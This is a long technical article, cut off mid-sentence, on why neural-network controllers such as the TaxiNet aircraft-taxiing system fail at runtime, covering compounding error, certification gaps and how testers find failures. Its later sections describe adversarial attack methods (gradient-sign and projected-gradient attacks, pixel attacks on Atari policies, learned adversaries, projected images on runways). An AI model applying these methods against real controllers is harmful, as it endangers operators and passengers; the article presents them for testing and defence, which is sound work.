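# Why learned controllers fail unpredictably at runtime, and how to test and contain them

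## What a learned controller is and what robustness means

A learned controller is a trained model, usually a neural network, whose outputs determine what a machine does next. It may steer an aircraft along a taxiway, move a robot arm or play a game against an opponent. Some learned controllers issue commands directly, and others supply estimates to a simple formula that produces the commands. Engineers use them mostly where hand-written rules are slow to write and break easily. For example, a painted line is easy to find in a photograph taken at noon but harder to find in rain, at dusk or under heavy cloud, and a network can learn to do this from labelled photographs. Such a controller can pass thousands of tests and still fail on an input that looks ordinary to a person, so whoever has to approve it needs more than its test score.

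The machine runs in a closed loop. A sensor measures the world, the controller turns the measurement into an action, and the action changes what the sensor measures next. A wrong action therefore affects the controller's next input, whereas a program that sorts photographs can get one wrong without affecting the next.

Training sets the model's parameters, the thousands or millions of numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. In imitation learning, developers collect inputs paired with the right answer, often the action that a skilled human took. A cost function measures how far the model's output is from that answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. The training data covers mostly the situations the human got into, and a good driver seldom gets into bad ones. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the right answers. The model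 tries actions and receives rewards or penalties for their effects, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to favour actions that received higher rewards. Aviation guidance has been slower to cover this second method. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, extended its guidance to it only in a draft released for comment in June 2026. EUROCAE's WG-114, a European working group that writes standards for AI in aircraft, plans its own analysis of the method for mid-2027.

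### TaxiNet

The running example is TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing built for a research programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. It keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway or taxiway. A camera on the right wing faces forward. From each image, a network estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*). A handwritten controller turns those estimates into a steering angle. The network has 24 layers (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*).

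The handwritten part can be very short. For a smaller version of the network, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) gives the whole steering law:

$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat{p} - 0.44\,\hat{\theta}$$

Here $\phi$ is the steering angle, $\hat{p}$ the estimated sideways offset and $\hat{\theta}$ the estimated heading error. The minus signs turn the aircraft back towards the line. The formula uses both estimates without checking them. If the network outputs an offset of one metre while the aircraft is exactly on the centreline, the formula gives the same steering angle as it would for a real one-metre offset, which steers the aircraft off the line.

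Fremont and colleagues describe TaxiNet as a simple prototype that Boeing never meant to deploy. Researchers still work on it. For example, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a contest for tools that prove properties of neural networks, includes a benchmark built from a controller of this type. Findings about TaxiNet do not carry over to Boeing's separate auto-taxi project, which follows radio clearances and detects obstacles by laser ranging.

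### Writing down where it must work and what must never happen

An operating domain is the written list of conditions in which a system is meant to work. In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA asks for one list for the whole system and a more detailed one for the learned component. The detailed list must give the range of each condition, how often each value occurs, and which conditions depend on others. Fremont and colleagues wrote TaxiNet's normal conditions as a short program for the flight simulator X-Plane, and the program fits that format well.

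| Condition | Range | Frequency and dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm | All times equally likely |
| Rain | None, or 25% to 100% on the simulator's scale | None in two thirds of cases |
| Cloud | Six types, from clear to stormy | Any type when dry; only types consistent with rain when wet |
| Starting offset | Up to 8 m either side of the centreline | Uniform |
| Starting point | Up to 2,000 m along the runway | Uniform |
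| Starting heading | Up to 30° off the centreline | Uniform |

EASA requires these definitions but doesn't explain how to produce them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, therefore proposes a standard table format.

A list can also look complete but lack a parameter that matters. Another runway crosses the test runway at about 1,450 m and hides its painted markings. That spot is well inside the 2,000 m range, but no row of the table covers missing markings. EASA uses the word "novelty" for an input that falls inside the listed ranges only because the list lacks a parameter that would have excluded it.

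A safety property is a precise statement of what must never happen. Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, this reads

$$\Box\,(|\mathrm{CTE}| \le 1.5)$$

where CTE is the cross-track error in metres and the box means "at every moment". Many of the tests by Fremont and colleagues started the aircraft as much as 8 m off the line, which would break the rule at once. For those they used a weaker version: within 10 seconds the aircraft must come within 1.5 m and then stay there until the 30-second run ends.

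Păsăreanu and colleagues used different limits, also from their industry partner. Their aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline, so that it never leaves the taxiway, and must never turn more than 35 degrees away from it. An aircraft 3 m off the line would break Boeing's 1.5 m rule but stay within the 8 m limit, so anyone claiming that TaxiNet is safe needs to specify which limits they mean.

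### Perturbations, attacks and shifts

A perturbation is a change to the controller's input, measured against a size limit. For camera images the limit is often a maximum change per pixel. If $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the altered one, then

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

so that no pixel $i$ changes by more than $\varepsilon$. The limit does real work here, because without it one could swap the image for a picture of a different runway and call that a perturbation.

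An adversarial attack is a deliberate search for an input, or for an opponent's behaviour, that makes the controller fail. *GUARDIAN* (2026) attacks a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second using projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the input in the most harmful direction while keeping the total change within a set limit. With changes of at most 0.021, the attack pushed the unprotected aircraft past its safety limits. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is about five of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image, which few people would notice. An attacker can also change what the camera sees without tampering with its feed. In EASA's example, someone projects an image onto a runway so that a landing aid warns the pilot of an object that is not there.

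Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in training and the conditions in use, and it can occur without an attacker. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a clear example from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace. Engineers there took a network that does the same job as TaxiNet, trained it only on morning images, and ran it at four in the afternoon. They chose the poor training data to provoke unsafe behaviour and see whether a runtime guard would catch it.

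Researchers disagree about how much attacks matter for a machine that nobody is likely to attack. Fremont and colleagues stress that the failures they found, such as confusion when the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture, could easily arise in real use, unlike pixel-level attacks. An operator with a well-guarded camera can therefore reasonably worry about the shadow first. Pixel-level attacks still show that harmful inputs lie very close to ordinary ones, but not how often such inputs occur without an attacker.

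### Average and worst case

Fremont and colleagues score each simulated run with a number, $\rho$, that is positive when the aircraft keeps the safety property and negative when it breaks it. For the 1.5 m rule, an aircraft that strays at most 1.2 m scores 0.3, and one that strays 2 m scores −0.5. Average performance is then the probability of a non-negative score when test conditions $x$ come from some distribution $D$, and worst-case performance asks about the lowest score anywhere in a set $S$:

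$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[\rho(x)\ge 0] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{x\in S}\rho(x)\ge 0$$

A single failure proves that the controller is not robust in the worst case, but no finite number of passed tests proves that it is unless they cover every case in the set.

In more than 4,000 random runs, the original TaxiNet met the 10-second requirement 55.2% of the time, which was low enough to reject it on average performance alone. The distinction between average performance and robustness matters when the average looks good. The crossing runway disrupted TaxiNet between about 1,350 and 1,500 m, which is 7.5% of the starting points in the table. A network that failed only there would pass 92.5% of random tests, but an aircraft taxiing the full length of the runway would reach that stretch on every trip.

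"Unpredictable" here means that the operator cannot tell from the test score which inputs the controller will fail on, not that its behaviour is random. EUROCAE's working group writes of the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI systems, but that wording is misleading for a network like TaxiNet, whose parameters stay fixed after training, so the same image always gives the same estimate. People have no way to tell by looking at a new image whether the estimate will be good, and their intuitions are a poor substitute. Fremont and colleagues at first included a tyre mark on the runway among their test conditions, then dropped it because its effect was negligible, while the shadow had a large effect.

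### Three aviation terms, and one meaning of robustness

Aviation engineers divide the question of unwanted behaviour into parts. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, distinguishes generalisation, stability and robustness.

Generalisation concerns inputs inside the operating domain but between the training examples. If TaxiNet's training images came from 10:00 and 10:30, an image from 10:17 tests generalisation.

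Stability concerns small disturbances. EASA defines it with a formula: for a network $f$ and positive numbers $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$,

$$\|x'-x\|<\delta \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(x')-f(x)\|<\varepsilon$$

In words, nearby inputs must give nearby outputs. (Here $\varepsilon$ limits the change in the output, while earlier it limited the change in the image.) A stable network can still be wrong. For example, a network that outputs "zero offset, zero heading error" for every image is perfectly stable but would never correct the aircraft's course.

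For Cofer, robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the operating domain. For TaxiNet, such an input could be an image taken just before 6 pm, in full rain, with the aircraft 8 m off the line. EASA uses the word more broadly to mean maintaining performance under all foreseeable conditions, including adversarial inputs and inputs from outside the training distribution. Fremont and colleagues use it in a third sense, from temporal logic, when they call their score $\rho$ the robustness of a run.

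From here on, robustness means keeping the safety property, or a stated level of performance, under every change in a stated set. The set might be all changes of at most 0.021 per pixel, or all times of day from 6 am to 6 pm. A controller can be robust to one of these sets and fail under the other, so a claim of robustness is incomplete unless it names the set.

### Why ordinary software evidence says little about a network

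Certifiers have long experience judging aircraft software. Under the standard they use, DO-178C, developers show that the code meets its requirements and give confidence that it does nothing else. They do this largely through two practices, tracing and structural coverage. Tracing links each piece of code to the requirement it implements. Structural coverage measures how much of the code runs during tests based on the requirements. If some code never runs, the developers have either missed a requirement or built a function that nobody asked for.

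Both work on TaxiNet's steering law. A reviewer can trace its minus signs to the requirement to turn back towards the line. A reviewer cannot do the same with the network's code, which mostly multiplies and adds, and processing a single image executes nearly all of it. Cofer objects that 100% coverage is too easy to reach and cannot reveal unintended behaviour or missing training data. Retraining a network on different photographs changes its weights and behaviour without changing its code. A network trained on morning photographs and one trained on photographs from the whole day could therefore have the same code and the same coverage report.

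A more basic problem with tracing is that there are hardly any requirements to trace to. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that developers typically train such networks from labelled data without any formal requirements. Boeing could write "within 1.5 m" because an aircraft's position is a number. A matching requirement for the network would have to begin "for every image in which the centreline lies one metre to the left", and nobody knows how to define that set of images mathematically. Developers use the training photographs in place of that definition. EASA (2026) therefore told a conference of aviation regulators that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process".

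The conventional evidence keeps a smaller role. It covers the steering law and can show that the onboard computer faithfully runs the trained function, but not that the function is the right one. EASA proposes to supplement it with what it calls learning assurance, which would require evidence about the data, the training process, and how well the finished model generalises and withstands adverse conditions. In 2023 Cofer judged that networks with a few well-bounded numerical inputs could meet such requirements and that complex ones could not yet. He did not count image networks such as TaxiNet among the simple ones. ED-324, the aviation standard for machine learning that EUROCAE's working group is writing, was still a draft in early December 2026, with a target publication date of 31 December.

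## Tracing how a small input error becomes a failure

A failure like TaxiNet's develops in two stages. First, a change to the image causes an error in the network's estimate. Then that error moves the aircraft through the closed loop, and the resulting deviation either shrinks or grows over the following steps. Someone diagnosing a failure needs to know which stage caused it, because the fixes differ. Better training images may reduce estimation errors caused by shadows, and a gentler steering law may stabilize the loop, but neither fixes the other problem.

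### Small changes that add up

Take the simplest possible network, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. It has 10,000 inputs, as many as a 100-by-100 image has pixels, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Each input may change by 0.01. Someone who knows the weights can raise every input with a positive weight and lower every input with a negative one, so that all the effects push the output the same way:

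$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1$$

Now let a coin toss decide whether each input goes up or down. About half the effects push the output up and half push it down, and they mostly cancel. A sum of $n$ such random terms is typically about $\sqrt{n}$ times the size of one term:

$$\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.01$$

Every input changed by the same amount in both cases, but the chosen changes had a hundred times the effect of the random ones. If the output were TaxiNet's offset in metres, the chosen changes would add an error of one metre, and the random ones about a centimetre.

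Running more random tests hardly helps. In a million coin-toss images, the largest shift would typically be about 0.05, and the chance that a given image reaches even 0.1 is below one in $10^{21}$. A network can therefore pass a million noise tests even though an equally small change would move its output by 1. The tests are still good evidence about noise, such as the grain of a camera sensor, but they miss changes in which the pixels' effects push the output in the same direction. An attacker can construct such a change, but a shadow can also produce one, because it darkens thousands of neighbouring pixels together and their effects need not cancel.

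Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general form of this calculation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With $n$ inputs, an average weight of size $m$ and a limit of $\varepsilon$ per input, the output can move by $\varepsilon m n$. Because the limit applies to each input separately, the output can move further when an image has more pixels. They tested this on a model that is a weighted sum, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by a quarter of the brightness range, which still leaves the digits readable.

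They also tested whether training on random noise protects a network from attack. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of digits that had been deliberately altered to cause errors. Networks trained on randomly altered digits did about as badly, misclassifying 86.2% and 90.4% for two types of noise. A network trained on deliberately altered digits misclassified 17.9%.

### Why trained networks have such weak spots

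The arithmetic above describes a single weighted sum, so it can't fully explain how a small input error makes a deep network fail. Researchers have proposed three main explanations, which can all be partly true.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute these errors to local linearity. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because those are easy to train, so over short distances the whole network behaves much like a weighted sum. If so, an attacker only needs to compute the slope of the cost function at one image and take a single step along it. The 89.4% error rate came from this one-step attack, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

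*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this linear account directly. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. On a strict reading of the account, an image and its attacked copy should lie in the same region. They did not, and the network was less linear along the attack direction than along random directions. This rules out the strict reading but not a looser one, since effects can still add up across many regions if their slopes roughly agree.

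In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues proposed instead that networks learn patterns that do help predict the right answer but are fragile, because a small change to the input can erase or imitate them. For TaxiNet, such a pattern might be the texture of the tarmac at the edge of the picture, which could match the offset in every training photograph and then change in light rain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) recounts the main evidence. Researchers altered images slightly to make a network label them wrongly, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. The new network did well on ordinary images. An altered photograph of a dog labelled "cat" can teach a network about real cats only if the alteration contains something typical of cats.

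More recent work points to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions to hold them. A feature is something the network detects, such as a painted edge, and it corresponds to a direction in the list of numbers that a layer computes. When features outnumber dimensions, their directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one partly activates others. If $v_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ its strength, the network reads feature $j$ from the layer's numbers $h$ as

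$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The sum on the right is interference. For example, seven directions spaced evenly in a plane are about 51 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also makes each neighbouring feature read at 0.62 of full strength. Ordinary images activate few features at once, which keeps interference small. An attacker can activate many features slightly so that they all interfere with the same target feature.

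Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in an artificial task where they could recompute the right answer after any change. The attacks found by a search closely matched those predicted from the feature directions, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 on a scale where a perfect match scores 1 and random directions score 0. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned feature directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

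That is strong causal evidence, but only for a toy network. In image classifiers with ten classes, the predicted pattern was clear when the last layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89). It was faint when the layer had ten (0.16), yet attacks still succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues therefore conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that a network can be vulnerable without it. Gorton and Lewis could change superposition directly only in toy models. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they showed that training against attacks reduces an indirect measure of superposition.

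Fragile features and superposition can both explain the mislabelled-image experiment. In Gorton and Lewis's superposition account, the alterations contain mixtures of features that are useful on clean images. Experiments on transfer, where an image made to fool one network also fools another, distinguish the two accounts better. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute transfer to networks learning similar weights for the same task. Stevinson and colleagues found that learning the same task is not enough to make most attacks transfer. All their networks did the task well, but only 5% of attacks transferred when the training data left each network free to arrange its features differently, compared with 98% when the data forced nearly identical arrangements.

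An approver doesn't need to settle this dispute, but transfer matters to anyone who plans to use a second network as a backup. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the outputs of twelve networks that differed only in their random seeds. When they designed an attack against one of the networks, the averaged output was still wrong 87.9% of the time. All this evidence comes from classifiers, which choose a label, except for Gorton and Lewis's toy models, which reconstruct their inputs. The weighted-sum calculation also applies directly to networks that output a steering angle or an offset, but the other two accounts still need to be tested on such networks.

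### What the loop does with an error

A simple model of how a deviation develops in the closed loop is

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + d$$

Here $e_t$ is the machine's deviation at step $t$, $d$ is the new deviation that the network's error adds at each step, and $a$ is the factor by which the loop multiplies the deviation already there. If $a$ is below 1, the deviation settles where the shrinkage balances the new error, at $d/(1-a)$. If $a$ is above 1, it never settles. Starting from zero:

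| Factor $a$ | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5$d$ | 9.9$d$ | Settles at 10$d$ |
| 1.0 | 10$d$ | 50$d$ | Keeps growing by $d$ per step |
| 1.1 | 15.9$d$ | 1,164$d$ | Grows exponentially |

After ten steps, the worst loop has deviated less than three times as far as the best one. After fifty steps, it has deviated more than a hundred times as far. A short test run can therefore make a dangerous loop look acceptable.

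A simplified taxiing aircraft shows where $a$ comes from. Ignore its heading, and suppose that at each step it removes a tenth of its estimated offset. If the network overestimates the offset by $b$ metres, then

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - 0.1\,(e_t + b) = 0.9\,e_t - 0.1\,b$$

One bad image with $b = 1$ pushes the aircraft 10 cm sideways, and after 22 good images less than 1 cm of that remains. Even if every estimate has a random, independent error of about a metre, the aircraft typically wanders only about 23 cm from the line. Feedback makes these errors harmless, but it cannot remove a constant error. If the network always adds a metre to its estimate, the aircraft will settle one metre off the line on the opposite side, where the estimate is zero. A constant error of 1.6 m would therefore break Boeing's 1.5 m rule. The shadow that Fremont and colleagues found is dangerous partly because it can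 stay in the picture for many images in a row.

The factor rises above 1 if the network outputs the offset with the wrong sign. The offset then grows by 10% at each step, so a deviation of 1 cm passes 1.5 m after 53 steps. Overcorrection also makes the loop unstable. An aircraft that removed 2.1 times its offset at each step would cross the line and end up 10% further away on the other side, so its log would show a widening zigzag.

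The effect of an error in the network's output also depends on the robot's low-level controller, which turns commanded positions into motor forces using one setting for stiffness and another for damping. *Tune to Learn* (2026) proves for a simplified joint that random errors in the commands cause position errors whose variance is proportional to stiffness divided by damping. The same command errors therefore cause smaller position errors in a soft, heavily damped arm than in a stiff one. In the paper's experiments, policies (trained controllers) with a higher training loss often performed better in closed loop, so a network's prediction error is a poor way to rank them.

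How much error a machine can tolerate also depends on where it is. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent on open ground can lose nearly all its sensor information and still recover, but the same loss on the bridge makes crossing virtually impossible. Likewise, a 10 cm push away from the centreline does no harm to an aircraft that starts on it, but breaks the 1.5 m rule if the aircraft is already 1.45 m away.

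In real tasks, $a$ is not constant. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added a small error to one action at thousands of states in 12 simulated robot-arm tasks and measured whether the resulting deviation grew. In human demonstrations of four of the tasks, the median growth factor per step ranged from 1.009 to 1.026 and was highest for hanging up a tool, which needs precision. Most of the growth came early. In a lifting task, the deviation at least doubled within 8 steps at about 70% of the states, but the same test over 24 steps found clear growth at only 21%. The equation with $a = 1.1$ therefore exaggerates later growth, when the geometry of the task limits the deviation.

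Goyal also let the trained policy react after the added error. Its reactions often stopped the error from clearly growing but almost never made it clearly shrink. The simplified aircraft recovers because someone wrote the correction into its steering law, whereas a policy trained to copy demonstrations has to learn to correct errors, and Goyal's results suggest that it often doesn't.

### How one mistake makes the next one likelier

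Small errors grow partly because the training data seldom shows the expert in trouble. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small error can take the robot to a state the expert rarely or never reached. The policy is more likely to make further errors on the unfamiliar observation, and those errors take the robot even further from the expert's states. This is distribution shift caused by the controller's own error. If TaxiNet's training images came only from aircraft within a metre of the line, images from an aircraft 3 m off would be unfamiliar even on an ordinary day. Test images from the same runs would not reveal the problem.

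In 2010 Ross and Bagnell showed how bad this can get, and *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) summarises the result: the expected cost grows with the square of the number of steps. The reasoning is short. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each familiar step, and after its first mistake may do badly at every step that remains. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of bad steps is then at most about

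$$\epsilon T + \epsilon (T-1) + \dots + \epsilon \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon T^2$$

If a controller makes one mistake per thousand steps, and every step after a mistake is also bad, a 100-step run will have about 5 bad steps on average. If each mistake stayed isolated, the expected number would be 0.1.

### When the error grows exponentially

The bound by Ross and Bagnell depends on how often the policy's action differs from the expert's. That makes sense for chess moves or words, where a policy can choose exactly the expert's action most of the time, and an exact match leaves no error to grow. But with a steering angle, a policy can come very close to the expert's choice and still miss it slightly at practically every step, so counting the misses is useless. Rounding angles to a fixed list only replaces the miss with a rounding error, which can grow too.

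Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that these small misses can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even under conditions that look safe. They assume the following:

- The machine is stable. The effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially, both with no control and with the expert in control.
- The expert always takes the same action in the same state, and both the expert's actions and the machine's behaviour vary smoothly.
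- The learner has only recordings of $n$ expert runs, each $H$ steps long. It doesn't know how the machine responds to actions, and it can neither practise nor ask the expert for more.
- The learned policy is "simple", which means that it varies smoothly, uses only the current state, and adds the same random noise (if any) in every state.

They then construct a family of problems in which a learner can bring its error on the expert's own states down to about $\epsilon_n$, a number that shrinks as $n$ grows. For any learning method that produces simple policies, at least one problem in the family gives an error in use of at least

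$$C\,\min\left\{1.05^{H}\,\epsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{M L^2}\right\}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $L$ and $M$ limit how steep and how curved the policy may be. Over 100 steps the factor $1.05^H$ is about 130, and over 200 steps about 17,000, until the error reaches the cap on the right. This is a worst-case result. It proves that such problems exist, not that a given robot faces one.

The core of the proof is a machine that could be either of two kinds, A or B, which the recordings cannot tell apart. Its deviation has two coordinates, and the recordings never show a deviation in one of them. Let $k$ be the policy's response to that hidden coordinate. For one choice of the proof's parameter, a policy that copies the expert on the visible coordinate multiplies the hidden deviation at each step by

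$$1.5 + k \ \text{ in machine A}, \qquad k - 0.875 \ \text{ in machine B}$$

The expert on machine A uses $k = -1.5$ and the expert on machine B uses $k = 0.875$, and each removes the deviation in one step. The learner has to pick a single $k$ for both. The best compromise, $k = -0.3125$, makes the deviation about 19% larger at every step in either machine, and using A's value on machine B multiplies it by about 2.4. Both machines would have recovered without any control. Machine A would have recovered because of a link between its two coordinates, but copying the expert cancels that link.

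Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a system of this type. As training went on, the policy's error on held-out expert data fell, but it performed worse in use. Random actions did better than all the learned policies. Developers usually take a falling validation error as a sign of progress, which would have been a mistake here.

The result is worse for machines that are unstable without control, where the error can double at every step up to a fixed cap. This holds for any learning method, even if the policy has memory or acts randomly. The proof requires a machine with enough state dimensions, because various tricks can avoid the problem in one dimension.

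### Ways out, and a dispute about causes

The result for stable machines assumes a simple policy, and Simchowitz and colleagues tested two more complex kinds. In action chunking, the policy predicts a sequence of actions and executes several of them before using a new observation. Diffusion policies generate actions through a random process whose spread can vary with the state. Both did better than ordinary imitation in simulations, and chunking avoided exponential growth in error. The researchers also proved that ordinary imitation is enough if the expert's runs vary enough around the usual path, because the recordings then contain the deviations that the policy will meet.

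In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) turned two of these ideas into guarantees. The learned policy does not react during a chunk, so the machine's own stability can shrink the deviation. If the machine is stable and the chunks are long enough, the error in use is at most a constant times the error on expert data, however long the task. The policy must execute the chunk, since predicting ten actions and using only one gives no such protection. For unstable machines, they add noise to the expert's actions during some of the recordings but store the action the expert intended, so the data include recoveries.

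A controller that uses chunking makes no corrections while a chunk runs. Robots commonly execute chunks of half a second to a second, and an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second would travel up to 5 metres in that time. Goyal also found that errors rarely shrank clearly during a chunk in his tasks, which casts doubt on the assumption that the machine is stable.

It is also unclear how often compounding error is the actual cause. In *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026), six methods that choose one action at a time succeeded in only 0.5% to 9.8% of runs. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) found that such policies almost always failed even with an endless supply of fresh training data. But in that second study, a policy that reacted to randomly delayed observations did well, which compounding error alone doesn't easily explain.

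Zeng and colleagues mostly blame a lack of memory. People remember what they have just done, but most of these policies receive only the last image or two, so a policy cannot copy a pause if its input doesn't show how long it has already waited. Zeng and colleagues compared policies trained on an expert that used both the past and the current state with policies trained on an expert that used only the current state. Long action chunks lost most of their benefit when the expert used only the current state. Policies with a long enough history did best when they reacted at every step. Zhang and colleagues had found that chunks still helped with a memoryless expert on the tool-hanging task, but Zeng and colleagues suspect this was due to a small training set. A developer whose robot fails in closed loop should check whether the task needs memory before blaming accumulated error.

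### Finding the stage that failed

An engineer can use the log of a failed taxi run to examine the network and the loop separately. Comparing the network's estimates with the aircraft's true position shows how large each error was and how long it lasted. A large, persistent error that begins while the aircraft is still on the line suggests a problem with the network and its training images. If the estimates were good until the aircraft had drifted, the drift may have caused the later errors, and the engineer needs to look at what started it.

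The engineer can next repeat the run in a simulator, using the true position instead of the network's estimate. If the aircraft still leaves the line, the steering law or the aircraft's dynamics are at fault, and retraining the network won't help. If it stays on the line, the engineer can put the network back and add one small error at different points along the route, much as Goyal did. Even a small misreading is dangerous wherever the deviation grows.

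## Searching for failures with deliberate attacks

Testers have to search for failures before a controller enters service, and what they find depends on what they choose to vary. Security researchers record these choices in a threat model, which specifies what can change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the controller.

### Choosing the threat model

| What changes | Who or what could cause it |
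|---|---|
| Numbers inside the software, such as pixel values | An intruder in the onboard computer or the link from the camera |
| The camera itself | Someone who can touch the lens, or ordinary wear |
| A surface or a light in front of the camera | Anyone who can reach the scene, or chance |
| Weather, time of day, starting position | Nobody in particular, since these vary every day |

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies physical damage to a lens as an attack on depth estimation. Flying gravel could presumably leave similar marks. An attack on pixel values is realistic if someone can get into the software between the camera and the network, but far-fetched for a sealed camera wired straight to the computer. Testers still use pixel attacks because they take less work than printing a pattern and driving a vehicle past it.

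The size limit is harder to choose for a controller than for a program that sorts photographs, where a common rule is to keep the change too small for a person to notice. Schott and colleagues point out that in control, some attacks make the task impossible even for the best policy. If an attack blacks out TaxiNet's camera for a whole run, no network could keep the aircraft on the line, so the tester learns nothing about this particular network from the failure. The limit also has to account for each sensor's units, because 0.1 could mean 10 cm for one sensor and 0.1 radians, or nearly 6 degrees, for another.

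In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's parameters. Developers have the parameters of their own controller, so they have little reason to test without them. An outsider usually has to mount a black-box attack, which works without the parameters. One common way is to find inputs that make a similar network fail and rely on them to make the target fail too.

### Following the gradient

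The one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on handwritten digits also works on controllers. It changes the input $x$ to

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

where $J$ is the cost function, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $y$ the right answer. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the slope of the cost for each pixel. Its sign tells the attacker whether to raise or lower that pixel, and every pixel moves by the full limit $\varepsilon$.

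A controller in use has no list of right answers to supply $y$. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used the action that the policy rated highest, assuming that a well-trained policy is usually right. They were the first to attack trained reinforcement learning policies in this way. They used three different algorithms to train policies that played four Atari video games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) from the last four screen images. Changing each pixel's brightness by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, often cut the score by half or more.

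That change is smaller than one grey level in an ordinary image (about 0.004), so it is lost when a camera stores the picture in the usual format. An attacker would have to alter the numbers after the picture is stored, so a poster or shadow could not produce this particular attack.

Huang and colleagues also concentrated the same total change on a few pixels. Four images of 84 by 84 pixels contain 28,224 values, so a limit of 0.001 per value adds up to about 28, enough to turn 28 black pixels white. This attack lowered scores the most. In Pong, it added a fake ball below the real one. Attacks computed on a separately trained policy were weaker, but they still lowered scores considerably in most games, even when that policy had been trained with a different algorithm.

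One of the three algorithms, DQN, produces policies that always pick the action with the highest score. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters that choice, so the slope is zero nearly everywhere and the formula can't be used to choose an attack. Huang and colleagues instead computed the slope from a smoothed version of the scores, and found that the DQN policies were the easiest to attack. A tester who relied on the zero slope would have mistaken them for the most robust.

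A stronger attack takes many small steps and recomputes the slope after each. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the standard formula, projected gradient descent:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any pixel that has changed by more than $\varepsilon$ back to the limit. Without the projection, 25 steps of $\varepsilon/20$ could move a pixel by $1.25\,\varepsilon$. Recomputing the slope helps because a network is only approximately linear, so the slope at the original image becomes less reliable as the input moves away from it. Random starting points also help, and the advantage over a single step is greatest against networks trained to resist attacks. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a shared library and benchmark for attacks on reinforcement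 learning, also notes that repeated steps often beat a single one.

### Training a second model to attack

Attacks of this kind are usually designed to cause an immediate bad action. In a closed loop, that action may do no lasting harm, as with the single bad image that pushed the simplified aircraft 10 cm sideways. A more dangerous attack would gradually steer the machine into a situation where errors cause serious harm, but the attacker would have to plan over the whole run.

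Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, therefore treat the attack as a reinforcement learning problem of its own:

1. An attacking network receives the machine's true state and outputs a change to it.
2. The program clips the change to the allowed size and passes the false state to the controller.
3. The controller acts on the false state, and the simulated machine moves.
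4. The attacking network receives the controller's reward with the sign reversed, so it gains whatever the controller loses.
5. After a batch of these steps, the training algorithm adjusts the attacking network, and the cycle starts again.

For the attacking network, the controller is simply part of the world. If the true state is $s$ and the attack presents the false state $\hat a$, the machine moves to state $s'$ with probability

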